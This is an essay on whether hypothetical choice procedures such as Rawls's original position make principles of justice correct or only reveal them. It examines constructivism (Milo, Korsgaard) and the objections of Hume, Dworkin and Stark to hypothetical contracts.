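# Do hypothetical choice procedures ground the principles they yield, or only reveal them?

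## What a hypothetical choice procedure is, and two readings of what it does

A hypothetical choice procedure is an argument that a principle is correct, or justified, because specified people would choose it under specified conditions. The best known comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked which principles of justice people would choose for their society if none of them knew who they were in it. T. M. Scanlon asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject. Some accounts of a person's good appeal to what that person would want with full information, and some proposals about advanced AI appeal to what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. Nobody in these arguments actually chooses anything, so philosophers disagree about what the imagined choice contributes. It might make the principle correct, or it might only help people find out what was already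 correct or what they already believed.

The same disagreement can come up between neighbours. Suppose a man is away for a week and the woman next door sees water running out under his front door. She breaks a window, climbs in, shuts off the water and, when he returns, gives him the bill for the glass. "You would have agreed," she says, and he probably would have. She may mean that she was entitled to go in because he would have agreed. In that case, if he would rather have a ruined floor than let a neighbour see his kitchen, she had no right to break in. Or she may mean that she was entitled to go in because a window costs less than a floor, and that he would have agreed because he can see this too. His hypothetical agreement is then only a sign that she had a good reason, and she would still have had that reason even if he would have refused out of spite.

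Philosophers distinguish here between grounding and evidence. One fact grounds another when the second holds because of the first. One fact is evidence for another when learning the first gives someone reason to believe the second. The votes cast in an election ground the winner's victory, while an exit poll is only evidence of it, however accurate the poll is. The dispute over Rawls is about whether his imagined choosers' decision grounds the principles they choose or is only evidence for them, and the answer depends on who the choosers are and how they decide.

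### The original position

Rawls (1999, revised edition; first published 1971) calls the imagined situation in *A Theory of Justice* the original position. The people in it, called the parties, have to agree on principles for the "basic structure" of a society: its constitution and its main economic and social institutions.

The idea comes from the social contract theories of Locke, Rousseau and Kant, but Rawls thought their starting points were unfair. Locke imagined people in a state of nature, without a government, who know everything about themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Locke assumed that most of them, including all the women and every man without enough property, would rationally give up their equal political rights to gain the benefits of political society. Those with property know what they own and can use it to bargain for better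 terms. So people who appear to agree voluntarily at every step end up in a state where only a small class of men can vote.

Rawls's remedy is to place the parties behind what he calls the veil of ignorance, where they do not know their class or social status, their intelligence or strength, whether they dislike risk, or their conception of the good (their own view of what makes a life worth living). They also lack particular facts about their society, such as its wealth and level of culture, and do not know which generation they belong to. They therefore cannot propose principles to suit their own circumstances. In Rawls's example, a man who knew he was rich might find it rational to propose that taxes for welfare are unjust, while a man who knew he was poor would most likely propose the opposite.

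The parties keep their general knowledge of economics, politics and human psychology, and they know that their society faces moderate scarcity and that its members have conflicting aims. They are rational in the economist's sense of taking effective means to their ends. Rawls also makes them mutually disinterested, which means that they try to advance their own aims and take no interest in one another's, and he assumes that they feel no envy. This does not make them selfish people, since once the veil lifts they may find that they have families, religious faiths and causes they care about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Rawls later compared the parties to trustees, who do the best they can for the person they represent and have no right to be generous at that person's expense.

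Rawls's parties do not know what they each want in life, so they rank the options by primary goods, which are things that a rational person wants whatever else he wants. The social primary goods are rights, liberties and opportunities, income and wealth, and the conditions of self-respect. A party who does not know whether he is a monk or a merchant can still tell that more of these will usually serve him better than less, since he can decline any wealth he turns out not to want.

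They do not invent principles from nothing, either. Rawls hands them a list and requires them to agree unanimously on the best entry, which one can picture as a series of comparisons in pairs. The list contains:

- Rawls's own two principles of justice;
- utilitarian principles, which tell a society to maximise either total or average well-being;
- the principle of perfection, which directs society towards human excellence;
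- mixed views, such as maximising average well-being above a guaranteed minimum;
- intuitionist views, which balance several principles case by case with no fixed order among them.

Varieties of egoism come last on Rawls's list, but they fail some formal conditions that he places on any principle of right. A principle must, for example, avoid proper names, which rules out "everyone is to serve my interests", and it must be able to rank conflicting claims. Rawls admits that working from a list is unsatisfactory, because there might be a better set of principles that nobody has yet formulated. He claims only that his two principles would be chosen over the others on the list.

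The first principle gives each person an equal right to the most extensive scheme of basic liberties that everyone else can also have. The second governs social and economic inequalities. It requires fair equality of opportunity for offices and positions, and it includes the difference principle, under which inequalities must work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. The first principle takes priority, so a society may not trade basic liberties for more wealth unless its conditions do not yet allow it to establish those liberties.

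Rawls explains how the parties reach these principles. No party can expect more than an equal share, since he has no way to single himself out for favours, and none has a reason to accept less, so they begin from equality in everything. They then notice that some inequalities could leave everyone with more, by rewarding training or organising work better. Because the parties are not envious, none of them objects to those inequalities. But whoever gains least is giving up an equal share and so, as Rawls puts it, has a kind of veto, which leads to the difference principle. Liberty takes priority because each party might turn out to have a religion, or some equally deep commitment, and would not gamble with his freedom to follow it.

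Rawls connects all this with a rule from decision theory called maximin, under which a person ranks the options by their worst possible outcomes and takes the one whose worst outcome is best. In his example, the worst outcomes of two investments are losses of $700 and $800, while the worst outcome of a third is a gain of $500. A person who follows maximin takes the third, although one of the others might have paid $1,400. A person would also choose this way when designing a society in which an enemy was going to assign their place, though Rawls adds that the parties do not believe such an enemy exists.

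The maximin rule would be absurd as a general guide to life, and Rawls himself gives a counterexample. Suppose one option yields either nothing or *n*, and another yields either 1/*n* or 1. If *n* is a thousand, someone following maximin gives up the chance of a thousand because the other option's worst outcome is a thousandth instead of nothing. Rawls replies that real societies do not face such choices, and that the rule suits only unusual situations, where the chooser cannot estimate probabilities, cares little for gains above what the rule guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options. He argues that the original position has these features to a high degree. The economist John Harsanyi also restricted what the choosers know, but he arrived at a utilitarian theory.

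The veil bears on whether the parties choose at all. No party can tell his own situation from anyone else's, so an argument that convinces one convinces all. Nobody can hold out for better terms, because nobody knows which terms would be better for him. Rawls imagines a referee who carries proposals between the parties and forbids coalitions, but concludes that the referee is unnecessary. Rawls says we may regard the agreement as the decision of one person picked at random.

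### Three kinds of procedural justice

Rawls says he aims for a procedure so fair that any principles the parties agree to will be just. This is a strong claim, and he draws a set of distinctions that help specify how strong it is.

If a group of people want to share a cake, and equal shares are fair, they can let one person cut it on condition that he takes the last piece. He will cut evenly, since that gets him the largest slice he can hope for. Rawls calls this perfect procedural justice, because people can say what a fair division is without referring to the procedure, and the procedure is sure to produce it. A criminal trial is imperfect procedural justice. The standard is again independent of the procedure, because a court ought to convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence. But no rules of evidence can guarantee that result, and an honest court that follows every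 rule may still convict an innocent man.

Suppose instead that some people gamble by making a series of fair bets, which Rawls takes to mean that the expected gain is zero, everyone joins in freely and nobody cheats. However the money ends up, the distribution is fair, or at least not unfair. Nobody can object that the winner should have had less, since there was never a right sum for him to have. This is pure procedural justice, in which there is no standard for a right outcome other than that people correctly followed a fair procedure. Rawls wants to base his theory on this notion.

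Rawls adds that a fair procedure makes its outcome fair only when people actually carry it out. Without that condition, one could justify taking a man's money by saying that he might have lost the same amount at dice, and almost any distribution of money would count as just. The condition is awkward for a theory whose central agreement never takes place. Rawls says that anyone can enter the original position at any time by reasoning within its restrictions, and in that sense people can carry out the procedure. But he also requires that the reasoning lead to the same principles whoever does it and whenever they do it. In this respect the procedure resembles a calculation rather than a bet, and a calculation normally has a right answer that it serves to find.

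A procedure can ground a result even if nobody has run it, so the comparison with calculation does not settle whether hypothetical choice procedures ground principles or only reveal them. A chess position is legal if some sequence of legal moves leads to it from the opening, even if nobody has ever played those moves. There is no further fact about legality for the moves to reveal. The example leaves open whether justice depends on a procedure in the same way.

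### Reflective equilibrium

Rawls says that we arrive at the conditions of the original position by working from both ends. At one end are conditions on choosing principles that most people find reasonable, for instance that nobody should be able to tailor the principles to their own case. At the other are our considered convictions about justice. We are confident that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, but much less sure how wealth and authority should be distributed. We describe an initial situation, see which principles would emerge from it, and compare them with our convictions. Where they clash, we can change the description of the situation or give up the conviction, since even the firmest conviction is open to revision. Rawls calls the eventual fit between principles and convictions reflective equilibrium, and a new case or a second look at the conditions may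 upset it. He notes that Nelson Goodman described the justification of the rules of logic and inductive inference in a similar way. On this account no single premise is self-evident, and the principles are supported by how well everything fits together. Because Rawls shaped the choice situation partly by looking at the principles it yields, critics ask whether the conditions already contain those principles.

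### What the choice is supposed to do

In *Contract Theory and Justification* (1998), the political philosopher Michael Sandel raises the main question by supposing that the parties would choose Rawls's principles and asking why that should give us reason to believe that the principles are just. He finds the answer hard to locate because Rawls seems to rely on two sorts of justification at once, reflective equilibrium and the social contract.

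Sandel's concession helps to separate three questions that people often run together: what the parties would choose, whether their choice is evidence that the chosen principles are just, and whether the choice makes those principles just. The first is a problem about rational decision, which an economist with no opinions about justice could in principle work on. It remains open. Harsanyi's answer is utilitarian, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Amartya Sen doubts that the parties would reach any determinate choice. Suppose, though, that they would choose Rawls's principles. One could take their choice as evidence that the principles are just because the veil removes a known source of error, much as an examiner who cannot see the names on the scripts gives more trustworthy marks. But a good mark does not make an essay good, and someone who accepts the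 choice as evidence can still ask whether it makes the principles just. Anyone who thinks it does must also accept it as evidence, since learning what the parties would choose would then be learning what justice requires.

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. The problem about hypothetical choice has the same general form, with the parties in place of the gods and justice in place of piety.

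On the voluntarist reading, the choice or agreement itself makes the principles correct or binding, though a voluntarist can still insist that it be made under fair conditions. Rawls gives this reading good support. He models justice on a procedure with no independent standard for judging its result. He also says that a society governed by his principles comes as near as a society can to being a voluntary scheme, because its members live under terms that free and equal people would accept. He calls their obligations "self-imposed". The reading draws some of its appeal from ordinary contracts. Dworkin (1973), in *The Original Position*, observes that a contract people have actually made is an argument in itself, apart from their reasons for signing it, but he objects to Rawls that a hypothetical contract adds no reason of this kind.

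On the cognitive reading, the procedure leads people to recognise something that holds whether or not they choose it. Sandel's argument that the parties discover rather than choose fits this reading, as does Rawls's reply to those who ask why anyone should care about an agreement that never happened. Rawls replies that the conditions built into the original position are ones "we do in fact accept", or that reflection could persuade us to accept. He describes the original position as an expository device that gathers those conditions together and helps us draw out what follows from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends him along these lines, holding that the hypothetical agreement creates no duties that people did not already have. Supporters of both readings can therefore quote the same book, and quotation alone is unlikely to settle which is right.

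"Recognise something that holds" is still ambiguous. On the tracking version of the cognitive reading, people recognise a moral truth independent of anyone's convictions. On the articulating version, they recognise what their own convictions already commit them to. Members of a hypothetical community might remain sure, after long and honest reflection, that birth fixes a person's proper rank. They would not accept Rawls's equal parties as a reasonable starting point, and would instead derive a hierarchy from an initial situation in which the parties know their rank. Their procedure succeeds if its purpose is to articulate their convictions. If its purpose is to track a moral truth, and the truth is that people are equals, it gives the wrong result.

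Rawls does not claim that his principles are necessary truths or follow from such truths, which fits the articulating version better. The two versions can also be combined, since someone might hold that our convictions, once put in order, are our best guide to a truth that does not depend on them. A defender of the tracking version has to explain why the choices of imaginary people who lack knowledge about themselves should be sensitive to moral truth at all. A defender of the articulating version does not have to explain this, but can offer an argument only to those who already share the convictions. They may still learn something from it, because a rich man, for example, may sincerely believe that people should not rig principles in their own favour and never have asked what that belief implies about his taxes.

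## The case that the procedure makes its principles correct

*A Theory of Justice* gives some support to both readings. Nine years later, in three Columbia University lectures titled *Kantian Constructivism in Moral Theory*, Rawls (1980) stated much more plainly that the procedure grounds its principles. Constructivism holds that the outcome of a suitable procedure of reasoning or choice fixes which moral principles are correct. Rawls denies that the parties use their impartial position to see an existing moral order without distortion. For a constructivist, he writes, "there is no such order, and therefore no such facts apart from the procedure". Jezzi (2016) examines this passage closely in *Rawls on Kantian Constructivism*.

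Rawls means the whole procedure, not only the parties' choice. It begins with a conception of persons as free and equal, which the conditions of choice express. The parties are in the same position, the veil of ignorance hides their particular traits, and they must choose principles that everyone in their society will publicly accept. They reason about which principles would serve them best only after these conditions are set. So a constructivist who explains why a principle is correct has to mention the conditions as well as the choice.

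Rawls contrasts this with what he calls rational intuitionism. According to the Rawls scholar Jon Mandle, Rawls thought this doctrine had dominated moral philosophy since Plato and Aristotle, and counted Henry Sidgwick, G. E. Moore and W. D. Ross among its English defenders. Rational intuitionists believe that first principles are true because of an order of values that does not depend on how we think of persons or society. On their account, a moral agent only needs to be able to know these principles and be moved by knowing them.

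The two sides can recommend the same procedure and still disagree about why it works. In later lectures on Kant, which Jezzi also quotes, Rawls describes this as a difference in the order of explanation. An intuitionist thinks a procedure is correct because following it properly usually gives the right result, which exists beforehand, as in a criminal trial. A constructivist thinks the result is correct because it comes from correctly following a correct procedure, as with the winnings from a series of fair bets.

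Rawls said that he wanted to describe constructivism, not to defend it or argue that intuitionism was mistaken, and he preferred to call first principles "reasonable" rather than "true". Jezzi thinks the lectures make the most sense if they involve moral facts that depend on what people would choose, though he offers this as a reconstruction and does not claim that Rawls intended it. Others have since defended the view more directly. Three considerations support it in different ways, and they do not all lead to the same theory.

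### Autonomy

Kant called reason autonomous when its authority comes from its own activity, and heteronomous when its authority depends on something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) sets out the argument Rawls drew from him. If reason only recognises moral truths and has no part in fixing what they are, those truths guide a person only if she also wants to follow what is rational. Their authority over her then depends on a desire she might not have. But moral obligations have unconditional authority, so the argument concludes that moral principles must come from practical reason itself.

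Christine Korsgaard, another Kantian, develops the point by distinguishing two kinds of realism. Both substantive and procedural realists believe that moral questions have right answers. Substantive realists think that some procedures are correct because they track independent moral truths. Procedural realists, among whom Korsgaard counts herself, think that there are right answers because there are correct procedures for reaching them. She objects that substantive realists assume morality's authority without explaining it. If it is simply a fact that deception is wrong, someone tempted to deceive can accept the fact and still ask why it should bind her. Korsgaard thinks that this question does not arise for a principle the person has given herself. On her view, people need such principles because they can step back from their desires and ask whether to act on them.

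A substantive realist can reply that Korsgaard is asking for too much. Someone who accepts that deception is wrong already accepts a reason against it, and if she then asks for a reason to act on that reason, a procedure will not satisfy her either. The same question arises for Rawls's procedure. Someone may agree that parties behind a veil of ignorance would forbid deception and still ask why she should care, since she is not one of them and knows who she is.

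Rawls has a partial answer. He ascribes to the parties only a thin "rational autonomy", roughly that of the people in economics textbooks, and reserves "full autonomy" for citizens who accept the principles in real life and act from them. Those citizens live under their own rules in a recognisable sense, but a citizen who has thought about the principles and rejected them does not. To call her autonomous, a constructivist must say that her own reason commits her to the principles whether she admits it or not. Korsgaard says this because she thinks that nobody can act at all without being committed to morality, and her case depends on that claim.

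Another weakness of the argument from autonomy is that it starts from how we would like to think of ourselves. On Jezzi's reading, Rawls allows that a theory of morality gains support if it goes with an attractive conception of the person that fits our considered judgements. It may gain some support this way. But a patient's humiliation at a diagnosis is not evidence that the doctor is wrong, and an intuitionist can say that people's dislike of a moral order they did not make is likewise not evidence against it.

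### Objectivity without a prior moral order

Many philosophers want moral judgements to be true or false, and want it to be possible for a whole society to get them wrong, but doubt that moral facts exist in addition to ordinary ones. Ronald Milo's *Contractarian Constructivism* (1995) offers them a theory on which moral truths are truths about an ideal social order. On this theory, lying is wrong if and only if hypothetical contractors would choose a social order that prohibits it. Milo says Rawls suggested this idea in 1980 and then retreated from it out of "timidity".

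Milo argues that a moral principle can be true because people would agree on it. This may seem circular, since people normally agree to a principle because they think it is true. Milo avoids the circle by distinguishing moral rules, such as "do not tell lies", from moral claims, such as that lying is wrong. His contractors choose only rules, without asking which claims are true. They have no beliefs about right and wrong, but they want things that nearly every human being wants, such as freedom from pain and being their own master. People with these desires, choosing for everyone, have reason to prohibit slavery. In his view, the claim that slavery is wrong is true because they would prohibit it.

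Milo calls a fact "stance-dependent" if it exists only because someone takes, or would take, some attitude towards something. On his theory, moral facts are stance-dependent but do not depend on anybody's evidence. If hypothetical contractors would prohibit capital punishment, then it is wrong and everyone who supports it is mistaken, even if no one has yet found a convincing argument that the contractors would prohibit it. This makes morality much more objective than it is on the view that a society's conventions determine right and wrong.

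Milo also shows why agreement on a test for wrongness would not end the dispute about grounding. Suppose everyone accepts that an act is wrong if and only if the contractors would prohibit it. An intuitionist can accept this and add that wrongness is a further property, which the contractors' choices happen to match. Milo claims that wrongness consists in being prohibited in this way. He calls the contractors' choice the "truth maker" for the claim that the act is wrong, and explicitly denies that it is just evidence for it. He also denies that the contractors create duties the way a promise does, and agrees that it would be absurd to treat a contract nobody made as binding.

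His theory achieves this objectivity but somewhat weakens the argument from autonomy. Milo thinks that people collectively have reason to choose moral rules, but that whether it is rational for a particular person to obey them is a separate question. A ruthless man may therefore act wrongly and have no reason to stop. Kant and Korsgaard wanted to rule this out, so a constructivist cannot combine Milo's account of objectivity with Korsgaard's explanation of authority without changing one of them.

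The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* points out that someone can be a constructivist about justice alone. The choosers in such a theory have reasons for their choices, but the theory does not explain what makes those considerations reasons, and a realist could supply the explanation. Limiting constructivism to justice makes the grounding claim easier to defend for Rawls's principles, since they could hold because of a procedure even if some other values do not. But a theory limited in this way does not show that we can do without a prior normative order altogether.

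### A public way to settle disagreement

Rawls himself puts most weight on a practical problem. Citizens of modern democracies have disagreed for about two centuries over how their institutions should express freedom and equality. He describes the dispute, admitting that he simplifies, as one between Locke's tradition, which gives priority to freedom of conscience, personal rights and property, and Rousseau's, which gives priority to equal political liberties and public life. If each side claims to see a moral truth, it can only explain the other side's view as a failure to see it, and the discussion stops.

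Rawls proposes that citizens look for principles they could all justify to one another, given how they already think of themselves as citizens. They would ask what free and equal persons would agree to, under fair conditions, as principles of freedom and equality. Nobody has privileged access to the answer. He says this search for a reasonable basis of agreement should replace the search for moral truth, and he does not assume that its results will apply to every society.

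This is a persuasive reason to use the procedure, but it gives little support to the claim that the procedure makes the principles correct. Two brothers who disagree about what their father intended for the farm may do well to let an uncle decide, and may be right to accept his decision, but that decision could still differ from what their father intended. Citizens could similarly use the original position to settle their public disputes while disagreeing about whether there is an independent moral order. Denying such an order could even make agreement harder, because religious citizens would have to give up a belief about the source of morality before discussing taxes and liberties. Rawls later dropped the denial and presented his constructivism as a political doctrine that is neutral on whether such an order exists.

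The disagreement may also return as a dispute over how to describe a fair choice, even between citizens who accept the general idea. Harsanyi's choosers, like Rawls's, don't know who they are, but they choose utilitarianism. Rawls answers that citizens should look to the conception of the person implicit in their democratic culture, or to one they would accept once someone had explained it well. This may narrow the dispute, but it appeals to something citizens hold before the procedure starts, so it supports the articulating version of the cognitive reading at least as much as it supports constructivism.

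### Whether constructivists are voluntarists

Milo's theory fits the voluntarist reading. He describes moral facts as "the product of human volition", in a broad sense of the word. But critics often use "voluntarist" for the cruder idea that a bare act of will can create value, so that if I decide cruelty is good, it is. Most constructivists reject this. Korsgaard insists that individuals do not make up the moral law as they please, because if they did, it would not apply to evil people. In a defence of Rawls's interpretation of Kant, Alyssa Rose Bernstein argues that the constructivism Rawls found in Kant is not voluntarist.

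Constructivists' choosers choose for reasons, under conditions that limit what they can choose, which protects constructivists from the charge of arbitrariness. But if the contractors prohibit slavery because it makes people miserable and takes away their control over their lives, one can ask why these facts do not make slavery wrong without any contractors. Milo can answer that misery gives each person a reason to avoid being a slave, but may give a slave owner no reason to free anyone. These separate concerns support a rule against slavery for everyone only when people consider together which rules to live under. On this account, the impartial standpoint adds something that the facts about misery and control do not provide. It is less clear that agreement adds anything, and Milo concedes that behind a thick veil of ignorance a single chooser would be enough and that talk of a contract is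 then only a helpful way of presenting the idea.

### Monstrous outcomes

If a choice makes principles correct, it seems that the choosers could have made torture right by permitting it. People have long raised the same objection to the view that actions are right because God commands them. An intuitionist avoids this problem because he can say that a procedure that permitted torture gave the wrong answer.

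Milo replies that we fix what we mean by "morally wrong" partly by pointing to clear cases, such as lying, rape and torture. If some imagined contractors would permit torture, we should conclude that we have described the wrong contractors. He thinks a theory that gave up the clear cases would no longer be a theory of morality, so he treats them as fixed, whereas a Rawlsian looking for reflective equilibrium would treat them as provisional. He keeps the list short to avoid deciding contested questions in advance. It includes torture for amusement but not the torture of one infant to save a million people from agonising deaths, because including that would bias the theory against those who judge acts by their consequences.

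Critics object that this assumes the truth of the principles that the contractors are supposed to make true. Milo answers that he takes the wrongness of torture for granted and uses the contract to explain what that wrongness consists in, not to prove it. This is reasonable. A chemist who wants to know what makes something gold has to begin with samples that everyone agrees are gold, though her choosing them is not what makes them gold. If her theory implied that none of them was gold, she would suspect that she had described another metal.

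The structure of gold atoms explains a great deal besides the chemist's samples, including the metal's weight and its resistance to tarnish. Milo's contractors, by contrast, match the clear cases because he has described them so that they will, so the match is no evidence that they ground anything. An intuitionist who thinks that torture is wrong simply because of what it does to the victim can match the clear cases too. Milo therefore has to rely on his theory's other advantages. He argues, for instance, that it explains why moral rules look like terms on which people could live together, without appealing to mysterious entities. He accepts that pain is a good answer to why torture is wrong. His theory concerns why causing needless pain amounts to wrongness, and his opponents think that this needs no further explanation, or at least not one that mentions hypothetical contractors.

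A constructivist can add that the objection is hard to make concrete. Contractors who share the ordinary human aversion to pain would not permit torture. If the contractors lacked that aversion and were choosing for people who also lacked it, the "torture" might not hurt anyone very much. The frightening case is one where the victims are like us and the choosers still approve, but a suitable procedure excludes that case because each chooser might be a victim.

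This reply works for procedures in which people choose together, behind a veil or under some similar restriction, but it does not help constructivists who begin with a single person's attitudes. Sharon Street holds that a person's reasons for action depend on their starting attitudes, once these are consistent and coherent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she accepts that an ideally coherent Caligula, who values torturing people for fun above all else, would have no reason not to do it. Korsgaard thinks that no one who reasoned correctly could remain like Caligula. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she says that a Mafioso cannot justify his conduct by universal principles and so fails as a rational agent. Several critics suspect that her argument works only because it assumes that humanity has value independently of the procedure. If they are right,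 her argument answers the objection by giving up constructivism.

Milo separates wrongness from reasons, so he can say that Caligula acts wrongly because the contractors would prohibit what he does, while leaving open whether Caligula has any reason to stop. Milo therefore does not have to call torture permissible, whatever the torturer is like. This meets the objection that a constructivist must approve of monstrous acts, though those who think that everyone has a reason not to torture will find the answer incomplete.

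### Several possible outcomes

What people would choose may be less definite than a constructivist needs. If the contractors could as easily settle on one principle as on another, there is no fact about which they would choose, and so nothing makes either correct. Milo expects this objection to his own contractors, who have only the desires that nearly everybody shares, because people still differ over, for example, how much suffering they would put up with to avoid a broken promise.

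He replies that the contractors need to agree only on a common core. Outside it there may be no truth about, for instance, exactly how large a sacrifice a person must make to save a stranger's life. The contractors might leave such questions to the conventions of particular societies, to be settled after the veil has partly lifted. Rawls also says in the 1980 lectures that his purpose would be met if the parties agreed on principles within a narrow family.

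The reply shows that the objection is too strong as stated. A committee that cannot decide between two dates in June has still ruled out May. In the same way, if every set of rules that the contractors might choose prohibits slavery, then slavery is wrong according to the theory, even though the theory leaves other questions open. Objectivity does not require an answer to every question, and many people unfamiliar with constructivism suspect that some moral dilemmas have no answer.

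Milo argues that the core contains more than vague rules such as "keep your promises". His contractors would allow someone to break a promise to prevent injury or death, but not whenever the consequences would be slightly better, because a promise that could be broken so easily would be useless to the person who received it. They would also require someone to save a life when the only sacrifice is wet clothes. These results are plausible and exclude at least one form of utilitarianism, but they are far from enough to decide between the difference principle and, for example, a rule that maximises average well-being above a guaranteed minimum.

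Rawls needs the contractors to decide between those two, and Milo says that the theorist must describe them much more fully before they can. The theorist has to settle whether they care about one another, what counts as rational for them, and whether there is more than one reasonable view of the good life, and has to argue for each answer separately. A strong aversion to risk would give the contractors a reason to prefer the difference principle. But someone who doubts that the principle is just can ask why the people who decide what justice is should be so averse to risk.

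## The case that hypothetical agreement adds no reason of its own

Other people can consider for themselves any reason a constructivist gives for making the choosers so cautious. He might say, for instance, that falling into poverty is much worse than missing a fortune. But he could offer this directly as a reason for the difference principle, and it is then unclear what the choosers add. David Hume raised the same difficulty about an older contract theory in his 1748 essay "Of the Original Contract".

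Hume's opponents held that people must obey their government because they have promised to, if only tacitly, by living under it. Hume replies that some moral duties, such as caring for one's children, come from instinct. Respect for property, promise-keeping and obedience to government go against instinct, and people accept them only because they see that society could not survive otherwise. Hume then asks his opponents why we must keep our promises. They will have to answer that society depends on people keeping their word. But society depends just as much on people obeying magistrates, so the same answer supports obedience directly, without any promise. In his earlier *Treatise*, Hume allowed that allegiance may have begun with a promise, but thought that it "takes root of itself" once people know the advantages of government.

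This argument depends on Hume's account of promises. Someone who thinks promises bind because people have a right to commit themselves will say that consent supplies a ground that the public interest does not. Even on Hume's account, a promise usually creates a new obligation. You have no claim to my ladder on Saturday until I promise to lend it to you, however much society needs people to keep promises. A promise is unnecessary only where the public interest would require the same conduct without it, and Hume thinks obedience is such a case.

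Hume also describes a people who welcome back their native prince after a usurper's rule. He says they consent because they believe the prince is already their lawful sovereign by birth, so even in their own eyes their consent does not make him sovereign. A critic of Rawls can say something similar about the parties, who agree to the principles because of the reasons for them. But Hume was writing about promises that people had supposedly made, and Rawls does not claim that anyone has made one.

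### A contract that nobody made

In *The Original Position*, Dworkin grants that the parties would choose Rawls's two principles but asks why this should count in the principles' favour. He supports his objection to hypothetical contracts with several examples.

Dworkin imagines a man and a woman playing poker who find, in the middle of a hand, that the deck is a card short. She suggests throwing the hand in, but he refuses because he knows he is about to win the pot. He would certainly have agreed to the suggestion if someone had raised it before the game, and she may tell him so. According to Dworkin, she means that her solution is so plainly fair that only someone with money at stake would resist it, not that he is bound by an agreement he never made. If he could show that the solution was not fair, the fact that he would have agreed to it would leave him nothing further to answer.

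Dworkin then supposes that the man would have agreed only because he badly wanted to play and his opponent would have refused to start without her rule. If he had really agreed, he could not have complained of duress. Since he never did, he can admit that he would have given in and say that he is lucky she never brought it up. So an actual agreement can bind someone who made it for a poor reason, but a hypothetical agreement made for a poor reason is not even evidence that the solution is fair.

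The poker case shows that a hypothetical agreement adds no reason beyond the reasons for agreeing. The agreement can still be useful, since asking what the man would have said before he saw his cards is a good way to discount his interest in the pot. The case also does not refute a constructivist like Milo, who agrees that a contract nobody made is not binding. The two players already share an idea of fair play by which they can judge the suggestion. Constructivists deny that people have such a prior standard for the first principles of justice, and a poker game cannot settle whether they are right.

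Hypothetical consent does sometimes matter. Dworkin gives the example of a doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding. If there is every reason to think the man would consent to a transfusion, this helps to justify giving him one, even if he later undergoes a religious conversion and condemns the doctor for it. His will was already inclined that way when the doctor had to decide, so he lost nothing by not being asked. But if he had already belonged to a religion that forbids transfusions, the doctor could not defend herself by saying that he would have consented if he had not known his own religion. Rawls's parties do not know their religions, so their consent is little evidence of how any actual citizen's will is inclined.

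The parties are more like a man who does not know what his painting is worth. On Monday he would have sold it for $100. On Tuesday he learns it is valuable, and no court could fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Dworkin concludes that what people would have agreed to in ignorance does not justify coercing them once they know more.

The example works because the owner is entitled to the painting's full value, including the part he did not know about, so selling it on Monday would have deprived him of something he had a right to. Rawls's parties, however, are choosing the rules that determine who has a right to what. If a gifted woman complains that she would have chosen differently had she known about her gifts, Rawls can ask whether she was ever entitled to everything they might bring her. The painting example does not answer that question, but it shows that anyone who wants to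 hold her to the parties' choice must argue that she has no such entitlement, and cannot rely on the choice alone.

### The dilemma about the veil

Dworkin argues that the original position cannot justify Rawls's principles by showing that they are in everyone's interest. He distinguishes a person's antecedent interest, which depends on what she knows when she decides, from her actual interest, which depends on how things turn out. Backing the horse with the best odds is in her antecedent interest, even if it loses. Rawls's principles are not in everyone's actual interest, because some people will find when the veil lifts that they would have done better under another principle, such as maximising average utility. At most the principles are in everyone's antecedent interest, which changes with what people know. A man with a ticket on a longshot might do well to sell it before the race for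 twice what he paid, but it would be unfair to take it from him at that price when the horse is about to win.

A defender of Rawls can reply that people should not choose principles using anything they learn about themselves when the veil lifts. On this view, the veil only stops them from favouring themselves, without changing their relevant interests.

Dworkin answers that the veil of ignorance does more than exclude obviously unfair principles. A theory that did only that would let people know all about themselves but forbid them to propose such principles. Ignorance also changes what it is rational for the parties to want. They choose cautiously because they might turn out to be anyone, whereas people who know their own talents might prefer less cautious principles that let them profit from those talents. Rawls's defender then has to say whether the less cautious principles are obviously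 unfair. If they are, they can be rejected for that reason before anybody enters the original position, and the parties' interests play no part in the argument. If they are not, the veil excludes more than unfair principles, and what is in the parties' antecedent interest need not be in the antecedent interest of people who know who they are.

The dilemma leaves out the possibility that the veil excludes unfair reasons, whatever principles they are used to support. Engelmann (2010), in *The Original Position Revisited*, gives the example of someone who says that a road should go through a certain place because his farm is nearby. Nobody would accept this as a reason in a public debate, though the place might still be the best one for the road. Similarly, Rawls could say that a woman's talents are no reason to adopt the principles she prefers, without first deciding that those principles are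 unfair.

But this does not explain why the parties should be cautious. A committee that ignored where its members' farms were would then compare soils and distances, whereas Rawls's parties, once they cannot favour themselves, ask what might happen to them and give most weight to the worst possibilities. We need a further argument that this is the right basis for choosing principles of justice. The parties' consent cannot supply that argument, because their consent depends on their already choosing in this way.

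Dworkin also finds it hard to see what the original position could add to reflective equilibrium. If Rawls's principles already fit our convictions, they do not seem to need the parties' support. Engelmann concedes that people could start from principles and convictions and skip the agreement, but thinks they would then need another way to keep bad reasons out. Dworkin still finds the original position a persuasive way to think about justice. He does not conclude that Rawls should drop it, but looks for a deeper theory that would explain why it is persuasive. Sandel later made similar points in arguing that the parties discover principles rather than choose them.

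### Whether hypothetical consent imitates actual consent

Critics have repeated Dworkin's objection so often that Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, calls it "the standard indictment". She thinks the objection depends on a misplaced comparison with actual consent. If a philosopher says that torture is wrong because hypothetical choosers would prohibit it, the fact that the torturer never agreed to anything is no objection. Hardly anyone believes that people must refrain from harming others only if they have consented to do so. In a moral theory, then, a hypothetical agreement is a proposal about what makes acts wrong, not a weak substitute for a real agreement, and it has to be compared with other proposals, such as the proposal that acts are wrong because they reduce happiness. Stark adds that a critic with general doubts about where moral principles get their authority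 would have to question actual consent as well.

Political theories are harder to defend, because states force people to comply. Here Stark accepts Dworkin's point. A man who weeds her garden has a right to $25 if she agreed to pay it, but not if he weeds it without asking and then tells her that she would have agreed, even if he is correct. She therefore criticises the philosopher Thomas Nagel for thinking that Scanlon's moral theory, which concerns unforced agreement, extends naturally to what a state may enforce.

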